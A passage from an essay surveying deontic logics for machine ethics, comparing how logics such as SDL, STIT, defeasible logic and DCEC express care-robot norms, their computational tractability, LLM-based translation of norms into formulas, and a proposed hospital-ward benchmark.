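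They answer that decidable questions stay decidable inside HOL, where Isabelle/HOL and another prover, Leo-III, can pass them to specialised tools. The designer also benefits when other people improve those tools. *Theorem Provers For Every Normal Modal Logic* provides some experimental support. It describes a program that translates modal problems for existing higher-order provers, and reports that this general method is competitive, at least for quantified modal logics.

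The reply is convincing for the work it describes, but it does not bound how long any particular question will take. Even if a translated question is decidable, the prover may use a method that sometimes fails to finish. Designers who have settled on system E might therefore do better to deploy a direct encoding into propositional logic, such as the one Rozplokhas suggests, and keep HOL for development.

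### Stenseke's tractability argument

Stenseke thinks that debates about moral machines have paid too much attention to human capacities such as free will and consciousness, and too little to what a computer can work out with limited time and memory. The argument applies to any agent with such limits. To follow a moral theory, an agent has to solve the problems it poses. Stenseke finds that most of the problems examined from consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics are intractable or even undecidable, especially if the agent has to find the best answer. Stenseke firmly concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

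The same reasoning applies to people if tractability also limits human moral thinking. A moral theory cannot reasonably require its followers to solve problems that no human could solve in the time available. Stenseke develops this idea as the "Moral Tractability Thesis".

Computational limits strengthen the case for simple rules. In one of Stenseke's examples, two populations cooperate equally well. The first came to cooperate after self-interested people had dealt with each other thousands of times. The second cooperates because mothers told their children always to be kind, though it does not know why kindness works. A ward robot might similarly do well with a short list of rules and exceptions whose justification it could never compute. Stenseke notes, however, that tractable defeasible deontic logic is efficient partly because it is restrictive. It applies obligation and permission only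 to atomic sentences and their negations.

The conclusion about perfect machines is weaker than it sounds, because "intractable" describes how the computation required grows for the hardest inputs of unlimited size, and a ward has a limited number of patients. For the problems in NP and co-NP, the argument also relies on the unproved assumption that they have no polynomial-time algorithms. Stenseke does not think complexity results make expressive logics useless, and points out that engineers verify software with dynamic logic, a modal logic of programs whose satisfiability problem is EXPTIME-complete.

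### Worst cases and measured times

Measured times are much shorter than the table might suggest. The Rensselaer program took a few seconds on the trolley problems, Isabelle verified Gewirth's argument in under a second, and the Pac-Man supervisor's prover needed about a millisecond per query. These times are compatible with the worst-case results because the examples were small and not chosen to be hard, and practical norms, such as a hospital's, don't contain 20 nested O's.

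But each of these times is for problems of roughly one size, so they do not show how long the systems would take with ten times as many norms. They are also hard to compare with each other, because SPINdle was applying propositional rules to a maze, while ShadowProver was searching for first-order and modal proofs. SPINdle could not represent ShadowProver's problems, so its speed doesn't show that it would have been faster at them.

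A polynomial bound, unlike a good average, also lets engineers calculate in advance the longest a robot could take to reach a verdict, if they know the largest number of rules and facts it can have. For an undecidable logic, they can only measure typical cases and set a time limit.

### Proofs at a desk and decisions on the ward

A time limit causes little trouble during design, when the computer can run overnight. But in LogiKEy's architecture, the ethical reasoner must check at least the most critical actions before the machine carries them out, so the patient has to wait for the answer.

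Designers could do much of the reasoning in advance. They could use an expressive logic to prove that a small set of rules gives the right verdict in every situation their model of the ward allows, and then install only the rules. At night, the robot would just apply them to the facts. The proof would not cover situations the model leaves out, so the robot would still need slower reasoning, or a human, for those.

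Whatever logic the robot uses, its designers have to decide what it does when time runs out. Under the Rensselaer group's 2006 rule, a robot that has not found a proof of permission does nothing. The double-effect program requires only that there be no proof of a prohibition, but in an undecidable logic, a program cannot always establish this. If the designers let the robot act after a time-out, it may give a forbidden drug because the search ended before it found the proof of the prohibition. Requiring a proof of permission avoids that mistake, but in an emergency the robot might withhold a drug the patient needs while it searches for that proof.

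## How the logics compare on the same ethical tasks

A hospital choosing a logic for unit 7 needs to know what each logic can express as well as how quickly it gives an answer. The table below shows how well nine languages can express the five care-robot sentences. "Direct" means that a designer can write the sentence more or less as it stands and draw sensible conclusions from it. "Encoded" means that the designer must first add a device, such as possible worlds as objects or a separate rule for each patient. "No" means that the published versions cannot express the sentence's main point. The marks reflect whether a sentence can be stated directly, not whether it is definable, and another designer could reasonably dispute some of them.

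| | S1: reporting a violation | S2: belief about a duty | S3: knowledge of oneself | S4: every patient, least harmful drug | S5: emergency exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDL | No | No | No | Encoded | Encoded |
| Dyadic logic (system E) | Direct | No | No | Encoded | Encoded |
| STIT logic | Direct | No | No | Encoded | Encoded |
| Input/output logic | Direct | Encoded | No | Encoded | Encoded |
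| Defeasible deontic logic | Direct | No | No | Encoded | Direct |
| First-order logic | Direct | Encoded | Encoded | Direct | Encoded |
| Logic programs | Direct | Encoded | Encoded | Direct | Direct |
| HOL embeddings | Direct | Encoded | Encoded | Direct | Encoded |
| DCEC and DCEC* | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct | Encoded |

First-order logic and logic programs can express S1 directly because hardly any rules connect their predicates for "forbidden" and "obligatory". For the same reason, they miss real conflicts. If another norm forbade incident reports, a program would list the report as both obligatory and forbidden and continue running, unless the designer had added a rule against this.

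SDL has no quantifiers, but on a ward with a fixed list of patients and drugs, a designer can write a separate formula for each combination. Another program must then work out which drug is least harmful and supply the answer as a fact. STIT's mark for S1 applies to Horty's full logic, which has conditional duties. The version for the two robots in intensive care would get a "no". Input/output logic can express S2 only with a modal base logic.

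The oddest result is that DCEC needs an encoding for S5, which a simple propositional logic can state directly, even though DCEC has the most operators of any logic in the table. New facts never cancel a conclusion in DCEC, so the designer has to write the exception into the duty's condition, as in SDL. As a result, a robot that cannot tell whether there is an emergency forms no intention to wait for approval.

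### Why there is no single ranking

Here, one logic covers another if it does at least as well on every sentence. DCEC covers every other logic in the table except defeasible deontic logic and logic programs, which both do better on S5. Logic programs cover everything except DCEC, which does better on S2 and S3. Input/output logic and defeasible logic do not cover each other. The result is a partial order in which some pairs have no ranking and DCEC and logic programs are both at the top. Ranking the logics by their number of "direct" marks would put DCEC first with four, but it would give a robot's knowledge of itself the same weight as an emergency exception, and many hospitals would not weigh the two equally.

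The order also depends on the choice of sentences. First-order logic and HOL tie because none of the five sentences quantifies over properties. If the hospital added "Two drugs that share every property relevant to safety ought to have the same label", HOL could express it directly, while first-order logic and DCEC would have to treat properties as objects. STIT and dyadic logic tie because no sentence has a deadline or depends on what the robot can bring about.

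### Lokhorst's meta-ethical robot

In 2011 Lokhorst described how a robot could automate part of such a comparison by testing several logics against its own standards before adopting one. The robot uses the same deontic axioms throughout, taken from the first deontic logic, which Ernst Mally published in 1926. These axioms use "if", and the robot combines them with seven logics that differ in what "if" means.

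The robot has four standards. It should not be able to prove that whatever is the case ought to be, that whatever ought to be is the case, or that a duty to do one of two things always implies a duty to do a particular one of them. It should be able to prove axiom D, which rules out conflicting duties. For each formula, the robot runs a theorem prover and a countermodel search at the same time until one of them succeeds.

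| Logic of "if" | Proves A → OA | Proves OA → A | Proves O(A ∨ B) → (OA ∨ OB) | Proves D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict implication | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Łukasiewicz's infinite-valued logic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intuitionistic logic | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| R | No | No | No | No |
| RM | No | No | Yes | No |
| RM3 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| KR | No | No | No | Yes |

The last four are relevance logics, which were designed so that "if A, then B" requires some connection between A and B. Only KR meets all four standards. The prover needed several hours to derive the first two formulas in Łukasiewicz's logic, and the proofs were about a hundred lines long. The robot did get an answer in this case, but KR is undecidable, so it might have waited forever, which Lokhorst admits would be fatal in a hospital.

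The four standards are weak, however, because SDL also meets them all even though it cannot handle S1. Lokhorst suggests a further standard, that the robot should not be able to derive duties from premises that contain no "ought", and reports that only R meets it. Since R fails to prove D, a robot that applied all five standards would reject all seven logics. The method finds logics with unwanted theorems, but it shows little about which norms a logic can express, because all seven candidates share one language.

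Benzmüller and colleagues' data-protection case is closer to what a hospital needs because they encoded the same norms in SDL and system E and compared the conclusions, but it covers only those two logics and one kind of puzzle.

### What the surveys found

*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) classified 49 papers that built an ethical machine or described one in enough detail for others to build it. Logical reasoning was the most common technology, but the classification lists only five systems that used a deontic logic, including the robots in intensive care and the Rensselaer double-effect program. Three of the five papers supported their systems with logical proofs, one gave example scenarios, and one had no evaluation. None tested its system's verdicts against the judgements of experts or ordinary people, or against the law.

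Over half of all the papers had no evaluation or only an informal one. Tolmeijer and colleagues also point out that a proof shows only that a system meets its specification, and assumes that the specification is right. That assumption matters for a logic in which norms are easy to misstate. For example, a valid proof from the misprinted test in the double-effect paper would show that a forbidden action passes the test.

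The situation had not improved much five years later. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, describe work in temporal logic, the situation calculus, deontic logic and several other formalisms, but find no standard way to evaluate any of it. Nearly half of the papers that started from an ethical theory or explicit rules had no evaluation at all. Zhong and colleagues think this may be mainly because researchers often leave their systems unfinished. Most papers on systems that learn from examples did include an evaluation, probably because a set of examples with human answers can also serve as a test.

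### Could DCEC be compared with other systems?

In 2019 Govindarajulu and colleagues wrote that direct comparison with other modal provers "is not possible" because no similar systems existed for DCEC. They planned to isolate fragments of DCEC that would allow benchmarks.

This was too pessimistic even for provers, because the group could have encoded DCEC's rules in first-order logic and timed an ordinary prover against ShadowProver on the same problems. Neither the 2019 paper nor *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* reports such a test.

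We can compare two programs' verdicts on the same case even if the programs use different formal languages. The closest thing the field has to a common task is applying the principle of double effect. The Rensselaer group, Berreby and colleagues, and Pereira and Saptawijaya all wrote programs that apply it to versions of the trolley problem, and all three permit diverting the trolley and forbid using a person's body to stop it. This agreement is reassuring, but it means the standard cases cannot show which program is better.

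The logics would probably differ on harder cases, such as the two dog-hitting cars, the painkiller that slows a patient's breathing, and the trolley with a barrier further along the track. The Rensselaer test is likely to fail the barrier case, as Pereira and Saptawijaya's does, because both depend on whether the good effect still occurs when the harm is removed.

### Which features ethical theories need

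Outcome-based theories need predictions and numbers more than they need modal operators. In Jeremy, an early program that Zhong and colleagues describe, the user enters how much pleasure or displeasure each action would bring to each person, and how likely this is. The program recommends the action with the greatest net pleasure. Its output is the recommendation, so no formula has to contain "ought". The hard parts are predicting consequences and deciding what they are worth, and no choice of logic makes these easier.

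Dyoub and colleagues conclude that deontic logics suit ethical systems based on laws but not consequentialist ones. This conclusion fits SDL, which does not represent the values of outcomes, but it fits Horty's STIT logic less well, because that logic derives an agent's duties from the values of histories.

Duty-based theories vary more. In W. D. Ross's theory, duties such as keeping promises and helping others can outweigh one another, so a program needs priorities or weights. Wright suggests that nonmonotonic deontic logic, implemented for example as an answer-set program, can resolve conflicts between legal duties while keeping the whole system consistent, as Kant's theory of justice requires.

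Kant's test of whether everyone could act on the same reasons needs something else. Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, express it in quantified modal logic. Suppose that agent a has reasons C for doing A. The plan passes only if:

◇P(C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x (C(x) ⇒ A(x)))

Here P means "it is physically possible that" and ◇ means "a can rationally believe that". The arrow ⇒ means that someone treats the reasons as sufficient for the action. For example, a shopper steals a watch because he wants one and can get away with it. If everyone with these reasons stole watches, the shop would lock the watches up and he could no longer get away with it. He cannot rationally believe otherwise, so his plan fails the test.

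The formula contains a quantifier and an operator for rational belief, but no operator for obligation. Hooker and Kim apply the test to the human programmer, not the machine, because they regard the programmer as the real agent. The programmer could use quantified modal logic to check a rule and then install it in a much simpler language, so the formula does not necessarily support the Rensselaer group's demand for several modalities.

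The test also depends on describing the agent's reasons accurately. An ambulance driver who uses the siren to get to a meeting with his boss could pass by describing his situation so narrowly that it hardly ever arises. Hooker and Kim therefore require the most general description that fits his actual reasoning. If he would also use the siren to collect his children on time, his reason is just that he is in a hurry, and his plan fails the test. A prover cannot check whether the programmer has met this requirement.

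Double effect is the most demanding of these principles because it combines prohibitions with causes, values and intentions. The Rensselaer group's later version adds beliefs.

Virtue ethics is harder to match to a logic. Tolmeijer and colleagues found no system based purely on it. They note that an agent's actions alone cannot show whether it is virtuous, because its reasons also matter. This suggests that the logic needs to represent motives. Zhong and colleagues describe later systems, one of which uses DCEC to formalise a theory that people identify moral exemplars by admiring them and then study their traits. Another gives self-driving cars a "vehicle character" that changes how much weight traffic rules carry, so that an ambulance with a dying patient may run a red light. This second system needs only numerical weights. Designers therefore have to decide what they mean by a virtue before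 they can tell which logic would express it.

### Language models as translators

Someone has to translate a hospital's norms into formulas, whatever logic the hospital chooses. If language models could do this reliably, a logic that is laborious to write in would become more attractive.

*PolicyKG* (2026) describes a program that translates institutional policies into SHACL, a language for checking whether data meet stated constraints. The program uses a language model to label each rule as an obligation, permission or other deontic type. Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model, labelled 86.9% of 443 rules correctly. Its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.709, implying that about 55% agreement would be expected by chance. On a sample of 50 rules, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each scored 88% and Mistral scored 84%, but the differences were not statistically significant.

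Labelling is only a small part of translation. A model could correctly label the first half of S1 a prohibition and the second half an obligation without capturing that the obligation applies when the robot violates the prohibition.

*Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) compares several ways of prompting a model to turn passages of law into defeasible rules. In one of them, one model picks out the atomic statements and another writes the rules. The evaluation first checks whether the rules capture the whole passage, then checks each rule's syntax, meaning, type of norm, conditions and choice of names, in that order. A rule that fails one check automatically fails all the later ones, so a low score for names may reflect earlier mistakes. The models also gave different outputs on different runs, even with a fixed random seed and temperature.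 Running the program again might therefore change the norms, so a hospital would have to check one translation and store it.

*Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) concerns a logic of what groups of agents can achieve, not of obligation, but its scoring method would also be useful for norms. When a sentence has several readings, a language model must produce all the required formulas to get an exact match. S4 would be a good test because its English wording leaves open what should happen when two drugs tie. If a translation is not an exact match, another language model judges whether it is still acceptable. The study does not test for logical equivalence because language models may name the same things differently, which leaves no shared logical model in which to compare the formulas.

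*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether models draw valid conclusions. It also includes problems about what must or might be the case, with sensible, incongruous or nonsensical content. On one inference pattern in these problems, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 41.67% and got none of the nonsensical problems right, but it averaged 98.33% when prompted to reason step by step. GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 100% on all three patterns of this type, so they are too easy to separate today's best models. They are also about knowledge, so a model that handles "must" correctly in them could still make mistakes about duties.

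It remains unclear whether a richer target language helps or hurts, because these studies use different texts, languages and scoring methods. A richer language gives a model more ways to make mistakes, such as putting a quantifier on the wrong side of "ought". But accuracy scores can overstate how well a poorer language works. If the target language has no belief operator, the reference translation of S2 must omit the belief or encode it some other way, and a model could score full marks for matching a translation that leaves out the point of the sentence. A fair test would have the same model translate the same norms into several languages, then compare the verdicts that follow from each translation. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* already has part of this set-up, since it treats SDL and a dyadic logic as interchangeable modules.

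### A shared benchmark

Zhong and colleagues mention two shared tests, an open repository of ethical dilemmas from 2018 and a simulated electricity grid for testing learning agents, but few researchers use them. Neither would show whether a robot needs a belief operator or only a well-chosen predicate.

A better benchmark for deontic logics could start with one simulated hospital ward and a fixed vocabulary for its staff, patients, drugs and events, so that every team formalises the same norms. Nurses and hospital lawyers would agree on the correct verdicts in advance. Tolmeijer and colleagues think people largely agree about everyday moral behaviour, so most scenarios should be routine, and contested dilemmas should be scored separately.

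The scenarios would work best in pairs, with the two scenarios in each pair differing in one respect. In one pair, the supervisor is also the night nurse in only the first scenario. In another, the alarm system works in one scenario and fails in the other. In a third, unit 7 could have unit 8's settings in only one scenario. A program that gives the right verdict in both scenarios of a pair probably represents the difference between them, while a program that always forbids the drug will get one of the two wrong.

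The benchmark should measure four things:

- **Coverage:** the share of norms and questions that a team can express without leaving out something that affects the verdict.
- **Errors:** wrong permissions, wrong prohibitions and failures to answer, counted separately because they have different consequences for patients.
- **Encoding effort:** the hours and lines of code needed to write the norms, and then to add a new exception.
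- **Time:** the average and slowest responses on the same computer, with 10, 100 and 1,000 patients.

A logic's designers usually find it easier to use than anyone else does, so a second team that knows the logic only from its manual should also formalise the norms. Some scenarios should stay secret until both teams have finished, because a team could otherwise fit its rules to the known cases, much as an early trolley program simply classified pushing as intentional killing.

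DCEC and logic programs would be a good first pair to test, since the table shows that neither can express everything the other can. If a logic program with a belief predicate gave the right verdicts whenever two job descriptions referred to the same person, and took less effort to write, the Rensselaer group's case for intensional operators would be weaker in practice. If independent teams using logic programs kept attributing beliefs to the robot that it did not have, the group's case would be much stronger than the knife argument alone makes it.
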